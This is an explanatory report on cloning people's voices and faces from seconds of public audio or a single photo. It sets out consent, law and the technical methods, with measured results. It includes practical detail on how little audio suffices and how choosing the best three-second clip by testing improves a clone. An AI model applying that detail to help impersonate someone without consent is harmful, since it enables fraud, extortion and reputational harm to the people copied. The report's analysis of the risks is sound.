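# Voice and likeness cloning from small amounts of public data: privacy, consent and the law

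## What is voice and likeness cloning, and whose consent is in question?

Voice cloning uses software to make new speech that sounds like a particular real person. Likeness cloning does the same with a person's appearance, in a still image or a video. Both start from a recording or photograph of the person and produce words they never spoke or scenes they were never in. Most people now have enough recordings or photographs of themselves online for this.

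The technique has welcome uses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) gives the example of the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. He agreed to have his voice cloned and used the copy to release his first song in over a decade. The report also describes fraudsters who copied the faces and voices of a multinational firm's staff without their consent and stole $25.6 million.

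### What counts as a clone

Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) surveyed the field in *Voice Cloning* and found that some papers applied the term "voice cloning" to any imitation of a speaker, while others reserved it for imitations made from a small amount of data. They define it as replicating a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system, which is software that reads text aloud. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, distinguish this from voice conversion, in which someone speaks the line and the software changes only the voice. The difference matters to engineers because a cloning system has to handle any sentence a user types. It matters much less to the person imitated, because both methods produce a recording of her voice saying something she did not say.

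Lawmakers tend to call a voice or likeness clone a "digital replica", meaning a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, uses the term for copies made with any digital technology, not just AI, and for both authorised and unauthorised copies. So a digital replica, such as the one in Travis's new song, is not in itself a wrong.

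A generic synthetic voice is not a clone, because it imitates nobody in particular. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the instructions for its current speech service, lists four ways for a customer to get a voice. The customer can pick one of thirty prebuilt voices, search a library of several hundred more, or have the software design one from a written description. Only the fourth way, replicating a real speaker from "reference and consent audio", is cloning.

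A human impressionist needs talent and practice to imitate a real person, and has to perform every line. Few would bother to learn an unknown person's voice. With cloning software, a customer who has a sample of anyone's voice can generate as much speech in that voice as they want by typing the words.

Edited footage uses what a person really said or did, though an editor can make it as false as a clone by cutting a sentence short or splicing an answer onto a different question. The boundary between editing and cloning is not perfectly clear. Sun and colleagues describe early speech synthesisers that joined recorded fragments as short as a single speech sound, which is an extreme form of editing. The Copyright Office's definition of a digital replica also includes recordings that somebody has digitally manipulated, so doctored footage can count as one.

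### Samples, models and who holds them

The short recording that a user gives the model to imitate is called the reference clip, or the "prompt" in technical papers. Turetzky and Adi (2026) note in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* that in practice a user cuts these few seconds from a longer recording, such as a video, a podcast or a voice message. For a face, the equivalent is a single photograph or video frame.

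Zero-shot cloning imitates a person from a reference supplied at the moment of use, with no further training of the model. A fine-tuned clone requires training the model further on minutes or hours of one person's recordings, or on several photographs. Azzuni and El Saddik also define a middle category, "few-shot" cloning, which they cap at five minutes of audio because they consider more hard to get in real life. That may be true for a private person, but it is clearly not true for anyone with a podcast.

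It also matters who holds the model. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, and its operator keeps control of it. The operator can refuse a request, record who made what, or delete a voice. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download, run and alter, and after the download nobody can refuse a request. Both kinds are in ordinary use. Google's service is hosted, while all four models that Turetzky and Adi tested are open-weight.

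### From studio hours to three seconds

Early speech synthesisers needed a new database of recordings for every new voice. Neural networks at first reduced this need only slightly. In 2018, a model of a single speaker could take about 20 hours of that person's speech, and a model covering 108 speakers took about 20 minutes from each. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, showed that a model already trained on many speakers could learn a new voice from a few short samples. The next milestone usually cited is VALL-E, a Microsoft system from January 2023. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that VALL-E could imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a three-second recording.

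Cloning a voice from three seconds of audio was not entirely new when VALL-E appeared. Wang and colleagues credit work from 2018 with good results at that length, for speakers similar to those in the training data. VALL-E handled unfamiliar speakers better because the team trained it on far more data, 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. It needed only seconds of audio from the person being copied, but it depended on recordings of thousands of others. In August 2026, more than three years later, the British campaign group Save Our Voices Now was warning that about three seconds is enough to clone a voice convincingly, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026).

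### A teacher, a stranger and ten seconds of speech

An invented example makes it easier to distinguish the people involved. A stranger finds a teacher's public 40-second school video. He uses ten seconds of her speech and one frame from the video to clone her voice and face with an online service, then posts a clip in which she appears to say things she never said.

The teacher is the person copied and the stranger is the user. A developer trained the model, and a host runs the service. These may be one company, as with Google, or the host may have downloaded somebody else's open-weight model and be charging for access to it. A platform, such as a social network, carries the finished clip. The audience in this case might be the parents of the teacher's pupils.

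*Not My Voice!*, a 2024 study of incidents involving speech generators, sorts people differently, by how the system affects them: those who are its subject, those who interact with it, those who suffer because of it and those it excludes. The teacher is a subject and also suffers, but these can be different people. In the ransom calls that the Copyright Office describes, criminals copy one family member's voice and frighten another into paying.

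Some Indian politicians have sent voters cloned versions of themselves. The politicians had consented, but according to a press report cited by the Copyright Office, the voters may have had no idea they were talking to a clone. Consent protects the person copied but does not stop the audience from being misled, which is a separate problem with separate remedies.

### Four moments at which somebody could ask

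Developers could ask for consent when they collect recordings for training, before anyone's voice is cloned, but they mostly rely on something weaker. In *Alania-2* (2026), the makers of a Turkish speech service report that their real training speech comes from public YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission to reuse a work. Some collections lack even such a licence. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of professional voice actors, describes a published model trained to recognise voices from about 6.95 million clips taken from commercial video games without the actors' agreement. People in a training set have a different grievance from the teacher's, since the model may never imitate any one of them, but the copy of the teacher's voice still depends on their speech.

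The next opportunity to establish consent is when the reference clip is uploaded. At this point a service can run a consent check, a step meant to establish that the person being cloned has agreed, though services differ considerably in how strict they are. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a process in which the speaker must record a statement and software compares it with the sample, so that a customer cannot give permission on someone else's behalf. The makers of Alania-2 require a live reading by the speaker before they will fine-tune a clone, but for an instant clone they ask only that the user declare they have consent. The instant clone, which is the tool a stranger with ten seconds of audio would want, therefore has the weaker check. The makers concede this, writing that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". If the stranger runs an open-weight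 model on their own computer, they don't upload the clip to anyone, so no service can check consent at this point.

Each new output also raises a question of consent. A narrator might agree to a clone that reads one audiobook but object strongly to the same clone selling a diet pill. Yet a service that checks consent when a customer first creates a voice can go on using the voice long afterwards. Google keeps a stored replica for a year after its last use, so a single recorded consent can support new speech for as long as the customer keeps using the voice. This is why *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of familiar voices in robots, ends by calling for people to be able to track, change and withdraw their consent, which a single signature at the start doesn't let them do.

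The last moment is publication, which is where the Copyright Office would place liability. In 2024 it recommended that people be liable for distributing an unauthorised replica but not for creating one alone. Liability would not depend on a commercial purpose, but would require actual knowledge that the item is a replica and that the person replicated had not authorised it. Under such a rule, the stranger could legally clone the teacher and keep the file to himself, but he would break the law by posting the clip, since he knows both facts. This leaves people free to experiment in private, but the law would apply only once the clip is already in circulation.

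### Why posting a video is not agreeing to be cloned

The stranger might rightly say that the video was public. Whoever posted it accepted that strangers would watch it, share it and perhaps laugh at it, but the video contains a fixed set of words that the teacher chose. A clone can say anything, and she could not have agreed in any detail to words that did not exist when the video went up.

*HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how well models reason about who is speaking, made cloned audio from existing speech collections. It states that the licences on those collections do not necessarily amount to consent to new utterances in someone's voice, so access to the cloned audio requires an application. The person who chose the licence may also not be the person speaking. Turetzky and Adi had to filter Creative Commons videos from YouTube because many contain several voices, such as those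 of hosts, guests and interviewees. The licensor was often not the only speaker, and sometimes may not have spoken at all.

Even a professional who agrees to record a known character has not agreed to have their voice cloned. *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle* (Mouron, 2026) discusses Françoise Cadol, the French voice of the video-game heroine Lara Croft. A recent compilation of the *Tomb Raider* games included several lines spoken by a clone of her voice, and the publisher withdrew them after a formal legal notice. If recording the character did not give permission to clone Cadol, it is hard to see how appearing in a school video could give permission to clone a teacher.

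Knowing what software can do with a public video is not the same as giving permission to be cloned. Even if everybody has that knowledge by 2026, it could only count as consent for recent videos that the speakers posted themselves. Silence is not consent either. The researcher behind the voice-actor study cloned some of the actors without asking, to measure the harm such clones do, and wrote that "we do not treat the absence of objection as consent".

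Cloning someone without consent is not always wrongful. A satirist who clones a government minister may have a good defence, and the Copyright Office wants any new statute to weigh free speech case by case. But a public video of someone should not be treated as their agreement to be cloned.

The teacher's case leaves these questions open:

- Which of the stranger's acts, if any, broke a rule: taking the ten seconds and the frame, making the clone, or posting the clip? Would it matter if he made no money?
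- Did the service handle the teacher's personal data when it processed her clip, and if so, who answers for that, the stranger or the company?
- Is a measurement of her voice the kind of biometric information that some laws protect specially?
- Does she have any right in her own voice and face, given that she is not famous and has never sold either?
- Could the host have stopped the stranger at upload, and at what inconvenience to honest customers?
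- Should the developer have offered cloning from so short a sample in the first place?
- How fast must the platform act after she complains, and what about the copies other people have already saved?
- Who has to prove what? At present she might find herself trying to show that she never agreed. Save Our Voices Now wants British law to put the burden of proving consent on the AI developer instead.

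## How does a model copy a voice or a face from one sample?

A cloning model can produce any sentence in the teacher's voice from ten seconds of her speech, because most of what it needs comes from other people. Ten seconds hold about twenty-five words, which leave out some of the sounds of English and don't show how she sounds when she is angry or half asleep. But the model's developers trained it on the speech of thousands of speakers or more, and from them it learned how voices vary in pitch, accent, pace and timbre (the quality that makes two people singing the same note sound different). The reference clip only has to show where her voice lies within that variation. The model fills in the rest with what is usual for people who sound like her, so if the stranger makes the clone shout, the result is an educated guess at how she would shout.

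Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E to predict how a recording continues, given the transcript and the sound so far. Each opening stretch of speech served as a reference clip for the rest, so this training also taught the model to clone voices, without a separate cloning task. To clone a new person's voice, the model continues a three-second recording in the same way.

### Measuring how alike two voices are

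A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording of speech. Researchers train the network to give similar lists for two recordings of one person and dissimilar lists for different people, whatever the words. To compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, they usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

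Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the teacher's video gives (2, 1, 2), a clone of her gives (2, 2, 1) and a colleague gives (1, 2, −2). Each list has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. For the teacher and the clone, the products of matching numbers add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by both lengths gives a speaker similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, where 1 is the highest possible score. For the teacher and the colleague, the products add up to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

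A clone's similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how two genuine recordings of the same person score. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, reported an average of 0.730 for real pairs of English recordings. Its clones scored as high as 0.738, so they were closer to the reference clip than the speaker's own second recording was. This can happen because a clone copies one recording, and a person's voice varies from one recording to the next.

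The score also depends heavily on the network that computes the embeddings. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) scored the same clones with three networks and got 0.766, 0.944 and 0.866. Customers therefore can't interpret an advertisement for a clone that is "94% similar" unless it names the network.

### Summing up the voice in one vector

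The most direct way to use an embedding is to give it to the generator. In MiniMax's system, the user supplies a reference clip and the new text, but no transcript of the clip. A speaker encoder turns the clip, however long, into a fixed-size list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, uses that list and the new text to produce audio codes one after another, 25 for each second of speech. Two more networks turn the codes into detailed sound features and then into a playable waveform.

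MiniMax trained its encoder jointly with the generator, whereas some other developers take an encoder from a speaker-recognition system. In training, the encoder received one recording of a person and the generator had to produce a different recording of the same person. If both use the same recording, the encoder's list of numbers can also carry information about the words, and MiniMax found that this degraded the results. When the words differ, only what the two recordings share helps the generator, and that is mostly the voice.

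MiniMax's own encoder made clones slightly clearer than a borrowed one did. The word error rate, which is the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong when transcribing a clone, was 1.25% with MiniMax's encoder and 1.40% with the borrowed one. But MiniMax's encoder scored slightly lower on similarity, at 0.730 against 0.746.

The list contains little information about the words, so it also works in other languages. MiniMax cloned Chinese speakers and had the clones speak seven languages, including Czech, with a word error rate of 2.8%. The similarity fell to 0.605, well below the same system's score within one language. So the stranger could post a clip of the teacher speaking Czech, though it would probably sound somewhat less like her.

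The same design lets MiniMax fine-tune a clone when it has more recordings of the person. The company leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only that person's list of numbers until the output matches the recordings better. MiniMax says this helps most with strong accents and unusual voices. Since each customer adds only one short list, a service could keep thousands of such clones without storing thousands of models.

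### Continuing the clip

VALL-E and its successors process speech more like chatbots process text. A neural codec, a pair of networks that compress and restore sound, first turns the audio into codes from a fixed list. A language model then learns to predict the next code. Qwen3-TTS, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a current example. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a codec that cuts each second of audio into 12.5 frames and gives each frame sixteen codes. The first code mainly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other fifteen add detail about the sound. The teacher's ten seconds of audio become 125 frames, or 2,000 codes.

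For this kind of cloning, the user supplies the clip, its transcript and the new text. The software joins the transcript and the new text into one script and places the clip's codes at the start of the output, as though the model had already produced them. The model then continues from there. In the recordings it learned from, the person who begins a sentence almost always finishes it, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E also kept the emotion and echo of the reference clip, so a clone made from a clip recorded in a school hall tends to sound as if it was recorded there too.

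Errors in the transcript show how literally the model continues the script. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, replaced one word in the transcripts they gave Qwen3-TTS and left the audio unchanged. With three-word transcripts, 65% of the outputs were suspiciously long, a sign of repeated or invented speech, though their test overcounts somewhat. With more than eight words, the share fell below 20%. The false word was audible in 7% of all outputs, most often as the first word. The model probably treats a word that is in the transcript but not in the clip as one it still has to say.

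In practice the transcript is hardly an obstacle. Turetzky and Adi transcribed all their clips with speech-recognition software, as an ordinary user would.

Qwen3-TTS can also work from a speaker embedding alone, without a transcript, so Baroudi and colleagues could compare the two methods inside one model. Continuing the clip copied timbre more closely when the clip was a clean reading. Using the embedding copied timing better on all four kinds of speech they tested, from audiobooks to air-traffic radio, and produced suspiciously long outputs less often (2.5% against 4.1%). The two methods' overall scores were nearly equal, which suggests that the choice of method matters less than how much the model has already learned. Alibaba trained Qwen3-TTS on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, about eighty times as much as VALL-E had.

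### Filling in a gap

In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to fill in missing parts of recordings. The model works on a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. In training, the team hid 70% to 100% of the chart, gave the model the full text, and had it restore the missing part.

It does so by flow matching, a method of turning random noise into data. Write *x*₀ for a value of pure noise, *x*₁ for the true value in the hidden part of the chart, and *t* for a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

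$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The model receives the mixture *x*ₜ, the part of the recording that is still visible, and the text. It is trained to output *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the speech, and training penalises the square of its error. If the noise is −0.4 and the true value is 0.8, then at *t* = 0.25, a quarter of the way from noise to speech, the mixture is −0.1 and the right answer is 1.2. When the model generates new speech, the true value is unknown, so the software starts from noise, takes a small step in the direction the model outputs, and repeats until *t* reaches 1.

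To clone a voice, the user again supplies the clip, its transcript and the new text. The software places an empty stretch after the clip, and the model fills the whole stretch at once instead of working from left to right. The software then cuts off the original clip and converts the rest to sound. It has to choose the length of the empty stretch before the model begins, and it estimates this by counting characters. If the teacher took ten seconds to say 150 characters, a script of 300 gets twenty seconds. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) points out that the transcript therefore both gives the model the words in the clip and sets the speaking rate.

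F5-TTS was a small project by current standards. Chen and Niu's team, at a university in Shanghai with partners at Cambridge and the carmaker Geely, trained the model on about 95,000 hours of public recordings, using eight graphics processors for a little over a week. They published the code and the model. Cloning models have since become easier to run. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model that generates speech in real time on a laptop or a smartphone.

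### Drawing a new picture of a known face

Much face cloning rests on the same idea. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turns a photograph of a face into 512 numbers, called an embedding, which are similar for two pictures of the same person. Arc2Face uses the embedding to generate new pictures of that person. *Arc2Avatar* (2025), which builds on Arc2Face, describes the steps. The software crops and aligns the face, computes the embedding and inserts it into a stock caption such as "photo of a person", where a description of the person would go. A text encoder, which the developers of Arc2Face retrained for this purpose, then converts the caption into the form that guides Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

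As with voices, the generator needs very little data from the target because it has already trained on so many other people. *FaceCrafter* (2025) reports that Arc2Face was trained on about 42 million face images. *Arc2Morph* (2026) shows that the model has learned a continuous range of faces rather than a set of individuals. It blends the embeddings of two people and has Arc2Face draw the face in between, which belongs to nobody.

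Developers differ on how strongly the embedding should control the image. *StyleYourSmile* (2025) found that Arc2Face preserves identity so strongly that instructions about pose and style have much less effect. *StyleYourSmile* instead adds a small network that translates the embedding into the generator's ordinary text signals. IP-Adapter-FaceID leaves the generator unchanged and adds layers that let the embedding act alongside the user's description.

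An embedding is much smaller than a photograph but not much safer to keep. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) rebuilds faces from embeddings using generators of this family. A company that deletes the teacher's photograph but keeps the 512 numbers may still be able to reconstruct her face, which is one reason to ask whether biometric-privacy laws cover embeddings.

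Older methods train on photographs of the person, usually several. *ID-LoRA* (Dahan, Yanuka and colleagues, 2026) separates these from the embedding methods and names two well-known examples, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Textual Inversion freezes the generator and learns one new "word" that stands for the person, much as MiniMax tunes one list of numbers per voice. DreamBooth changes the generator itself. Many people now use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Training takes more work than supplying one photograph, but several photographs can show the person's hair and build, while an embedding comes from a tight crop of the face and holds little about either.

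### Making one photograph speak

To make a video of the teacher talking, the stranger needs her face to move in time with the cloned speech. Programmers first did this with hand-written rules for the mouth. According to *Seeing Voices* (2025), researchers began training models in 2017 to generate facial motion directly from sound.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-Enhanced Implicit Motion Learning for Audio-Driven Portrait Animation*, use two networks to animate a still picture of a person to match speech. The first predicts from the speech and the picture how the person should move, and the second renders a video of that movement. Separating motion from appearance lets the system learn how people move when they talk from videos of anyone and apply it to a face it has never processed.

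Other systems build a three-dimensional head. *Audio-Driven Universal Gaussian Head Avatars* (2025) starts with a general model of human heads and adapts it to a new person from a single still capture or a short video. A photograph of a person with a closed mouth doesn't show the teeth, so the model has to generate plausible ones.

*AudioLift* (2026) also needs only one picture, which can be a painting. Its demonstrations include a Van Gogh self-portrait speaking English and Petrus Christus's portrait of a young woman, from about 1470, speaking Swahili. The photographs of real people in the demonstrations have Creative Commons licences in the names of the photographers, not the people shown.

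The usual way to measure how well such a video keeps a likeness is to compare face embeddings from several frames with the original picture. Dahan and colleagues noticed that systems which barely moved the lips scored better because a still face stays closer to that picture, so a high score can be a sign of a bad video.

### Adding cloning to a general video generator

When a stranger clones a person's voice with one tool and animates their face with another, the sound and picture don't quite match. Dahan and colleagues point out that if the reference clip was recorded in a quiet studio, a voice-cloning tool will keep the studio sound even when the scene is a windy street. General audio-video generators avoid this mismatch because they make the picture and sound together from a typed description. Until recently, though, users could ask them for a kind of voice but not for a particular person's.

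Mikheev and colleagues, at Kandinsky Lab in Moscow, added that control to their own generator, which has five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They made two changes. The software now encodes a reference clip and places it in front of the audio that the model is about to generate, and the model's existing layers let the new speech draw on it. This needs no new parts. The software also computes a speaker embedding of 1,024 numbers, using an encoder that Alibaba had published with Qwen3-TTS. One new layer converts the embedding into a scaling *γ* and a shift *β* for each of the 896 values *h* with which the model represents a moment of sound:

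$$h \;\rightarrow\; h\,(1+\gamma)+\beta$$

The team initially set every weight in the new layer to zero. This makes *γ* and *β* zero too, so *h* stays the same and the generator behaves exactly as it did without the layer. Training gradually moves the weights away from zero, which adds control over the voice without damaging what the model could already do. If *h* is 0.5, for example, a *γ* of 0.2 and a *β* of 0.1 would later change it to 0.7. The layer has about 1.8 million weights, less than 0.04% of the model.

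The phrase "a single layer" understates the work, because the team later fine-tuned the entire generator and relied on an encoder that someone else had paid to train. The team describes the training as comparatively short, but the only length it gives is a warm-up of 8,000 steps. Without the total number of steps or the computing hours, nobody can estimate the cost.

Mikheev and colleagues compared their voice generator with five other cloning systems on 674 sentences from 30 English speakers. Their generator had the highest similarity to the original voices on all three embedding networks, by an average of 0.041 over its closest rival, the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS. But its word error rate was 5.76%, against 0.81% for that rival. They say dedicated speech systems tend to tidy a voice until it sounds clean and studio-like, while theirs reproduces the recording with all its quirks and occasionally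 invents a word. The reference clips were all studio recordings, so its lead in similarity may not hold for a clip from a school video.

Dahan and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University, do report how much data and computing they used, so their paper is better evidence of what cloning requires. They adapted LTX-2, an open-weight audio-video generator, using about 3,000 training pairs and 6,000 training steps on one graphics processor. They trained a LoRA add-on and left the original generator unchanged. Without any training on a new person, the adapted model can take one image, a short voice clip and a typed description of a scene, and generate the person speaking in that scene.

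Part of their improvement comes from a trick at the moment of use. The model makes each prediction twice, once with the reference clip and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

With *s* set to 4, as in their tests, predictions of 0.2 without the clip and 0.3 with it become 0.6. This exaggerates whatever sets the voice apart, a little like a caricature. Turning this off lowered speaker similarity from 0.477 to 0.438.

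Paid annotators compared the Tel Aviv videos with those of Kling 2.6 Pro, a commercial generator that also clones voices. They judged the voice in the Tel Aviv videos closer to the real person's 73% of the time, and Kling's closer 20% of the time. The test was small, with 35 pairs of videos and eight speakers.

Larger companies are adding the same ability with far more data. *MM-Sonate* (2026), which Dahan and colleagues say used about 100 million training pairs, clones voices about as faithfully as dedicated speech systems. *Identity as Presence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a model that puts several people into one scene. Each person's face and voice share a label so that the model doesn't give one person's voice to another.

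The Tel Aviv result suggests that this scale is optional. If a developer publishes an open-weight generator without voice cloning, a university group can add it with one processor. The group did need the weights to do this, and the operator of a hosted generator does not release them.

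## How little audio or imagery is enough?

Current open-weight models can clone a voice from three seconds of ordinary online speech well enough that speaker-recognition software would, on average, match the clone to the real person. Ten seconds gives a noticeably closer copy, but the gains shrink beyond that. Researchers disagree about where the gains stop, mostly because they tested different models on different recordings and measured likeness in different ways. Many systems need only one photograph to clone a face.

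### Three, five and ten seconds from YouTube

Researchers often test cloning on audiobooks or studio readings, which are much cleaner than anything a stranger would take from a school video. Turetzky and Adi used audio closer to what a stranger could get. They collected English YouTube videos in which one person does most of the talking and took a random 30-second stretch from each. They cut ten clips of three seconds, six of five seconds and three of ten seconds from each stretch. Each model used every clip as the reference for five new sentences and generated each sentence three times.

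The researchers compared the clones with three other passages from the same video, not with the reference clip, which avoids rewarding a clone for copying the quirks of one clip. The table gives the mean speaker similarity for three open-weight models over 400 videos. The last column is for three-second clips that the researchers picked by testing, as explained below.

| Model | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 seconds, well chosen |
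|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.622 | 0.620 |
| F5-TTS | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.663 | 0.637 |

Going from three seconds to five raised the scores about as much as going from five to ten, so the average gain per added second was more than twice as large in the first range as in the second.

The average three-second clone in the table scores above two thresholds used to judge whether recordings are of the same voice. Turetzky and Adi treated two recordings as the same voice if their similarity was above 0.5, so that no one would appear in both their training and test data. The makers of Alania-2 use the same type of embedding network, with a threshold of 0.45, to check that a customer owns the voice they want to fine-tune. In a trial with 13 people, that threshold rejected about one genuine reading in 200 and accepted about one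 impostor in 220. In a live test, a different speaker scored 0.20.

The comparison slightly overstates how well the clones match the speaker. Turetzky and Adi compared them with passages from the same video as the reference clip, so the passages shared its microphone and room, and an embedding picks up some of both. Alania-2's threshold comes from pairs of readings made in separate recordings, which is a harder test to pass.

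Longer clips also made failures rarer for at least some models. An output counted as a failure if at least half the words were wrong or the speech ran on for 25 seconds or more. F5-TTS failed 3.2% of the time with three-second clips and 1.4% with ten-second clips, while Chatterbox failed about 0.5% of the time at every length. Software that estimates how natural a voice sounds gave almost the same ratings at three seconds as at ten, so the extra seconds mainly bring the voice closer to the person's own.

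### Choosing the right three seconds

A stranger can choose which three seconds of audio to use. To measure how much this helps, Turetzky and Adi generated a dozen test outputs from every clip, kept the clip whose clones scored highest, and judged it on a sentence they had not used for the choice. Among three-second clips, this raised similarity by 0.077 for Qwen3-TTS and by about 0.1 for the other two models. The chosen three-second clip beat the average five-second clip on all three models and matched the average ten-second clip on Chatterbox. Choosing among ten-second clips added only 0.02 to 0.03, partly because there were three to choose from instead of ten.

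This kind of search takes little computing time. Turetzky and Adi needed between 1 and 2.5 seconds of processor time per output, so testing ten clips would take two to five minutes on one graphics card. The ranking of clips by how close a voice they gave was also largely similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.88 after correcting for measurement noise. If a stranger finds a good clip with a free model, it will probably work well on other models too.

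Choosing the clip with the best predicted sound quality made the clones sound more natural but left their similarity to the speaker almost unchanged. Turetzky and Adi also trained a small network to choose clips from their audio alone, which cut word errors by a third to two fifths but did not improve similarity. The only method that worked well for similarity was to make the clones and score them.

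### Where the gains level off

Mikheev and colleagues found the earliest plateau. When they lengthened the reference clip for their audio-video generator from about one second, similarity rose until four seconds and then stayed almost level. On one of their embedding networks, similarity fell sharply below two seconds, and they suspect that at such lengths the speaker encoder fails before the generator does. The plateau may come from how they trained the model. They used references of at most four seconds, and usually 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for speech, so the model had little opportunity to learn to use longer ones.

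A different design can use much more audio. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on whole utterances to compress each reference clip into eight lists of numbers, whatever the clip's length. They tested it on 30 people, using clips from the start of one recording and scoring the clones against a different recording of the same person. The similarity was 0.378 with 3 seconds of audio, 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. The first two doublings in length each added 0.07 and the last added 0.05, so the gains were shrinking slowly but had not stopped by 24 seconds.

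Short clips probably hurt cloning more than these figures suggest. The model also uses an ordinary speaker embedding, which Ma's team always computed from the full 24 seconds. Their three-second clones therefore used 21 more seconds of speech than a stranger with a three-second clip would have.

For Alania-2, voice similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, in a small test of four speakers and three texts. Longer clips made the speech less accurate. The character error rate, which counts mistakes letter by letter, reached 47% with a 60-second clip and 90% with two minutes. When the model continued the clip instead of only taking the voice from it, the output was already unusable at 20 seconds because the model skipped about half of every text.

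The broadest evidence comes from *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same tests on 18 open models. On audiobook speech, similarity to the original voice rose fastest over the first few seconds of sample audio, and the gains faded after roughly 8 to 12 seconds. The stronger models, such as CosyVoice and Higgs, kept improving, but two weaker ones, StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech, improved little even with long clips.

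Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, follows a similar curve. *Rhythm Controllable and Efficient Zero-Shot Voice Conversion via Shortcut Flow Matching* (2025) reports that its system achieved higher similarity than most competing systems even with clips under two seconds, and that longer clips raised similarity considerably before it levelled off.

Listeners seem less sensitive than software to the length of the reference clip. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how closely clones matched the speaker on a five-point scale. The average was 3.87 for two-second clips, 3.94 for four seconds, 4.02 for six and 4.03 for eight, each with a margin of about 0.1. They conclude that quality saturates at around six to eight seconds. But the gain from two seconds to eight is only 0.16 points, and the margins for neighbouring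 lengths overlap, so the test can't show precisely where the plateau begins. It is better evidence that the model made tolerable clones from two seconds of audio. The model's design may also contribute to the small gain, since it reduces the reference clip to one average, which each additional second changes less.

The choice of embedding network also shifts the scores. In Turetzky and Adi's test, F5-TTS scored 0.603 with five-second clips. Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot TTS with Enhanced Audio Prompts*, got 0.24 from the same model with clips averaging 5.5 seconds. They had trained it further on spontaneous speech, tested it on spontaneous speech, and used a different embedding network, and their results don't show how much each of these contributed. Within their test, longer clips, averaging 7.7 seconds, raised the score to 0.35. These low scores don't establish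 that F5-TTS fails on real-world audio.

In most of these studies, each added second of audio helps most within the first five to ten seconds. The point at which extra audio stops helping much depends more on the model than on the voice.

### What minutes of speech add

The basic sound of a person's voice stays fairly constant from one sentence to the next, so a short clip can capture it. Their manner of speaking varies much more, and Ma and colleagues showed that a clone copies the manner of the particular clip. When the clip was read quickly, the clone's new sentences were 7% shorter than with a normal reading. A slow clip made them 13% longer, and a high-pitched one raised the clone's pitch by six semitones, or half an octave. A clone made from ten seconds of a teacher addressing a hall full of children will therefore tend to speak that way to everyone.

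Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, tested whether longer recordings produce more accurate clones. They added an encoder for long recordings to Qwen3-TTS and gave it between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of each person's speech, then compared the clones with recordings of the same people reading the same sentences. Voice similarity barely changed over that range. Speaking rate, emphasis and intonation moved closer to the real person's as the recordings got longer, but usually stopped improving at about ten minutes.

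The line for voice is flat partly because the team left the sound of the voice to Qwen3-TTS's existing speaker encoder and built the new part to handle rhythm and intonation. But a second comparison supports the finding. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-TTS on each of the 37 speakers, using an average of about 1.7 hours of speech per person. Similarity rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 in Chinese and from 0.77 to 0.78 in English, compared with the ordinary model using a ten-second clip. Qwen3-TTS had been trained on millions of hours of speech, and it needed only ten seconds from a new speaker to capture nearly everything this score measures.

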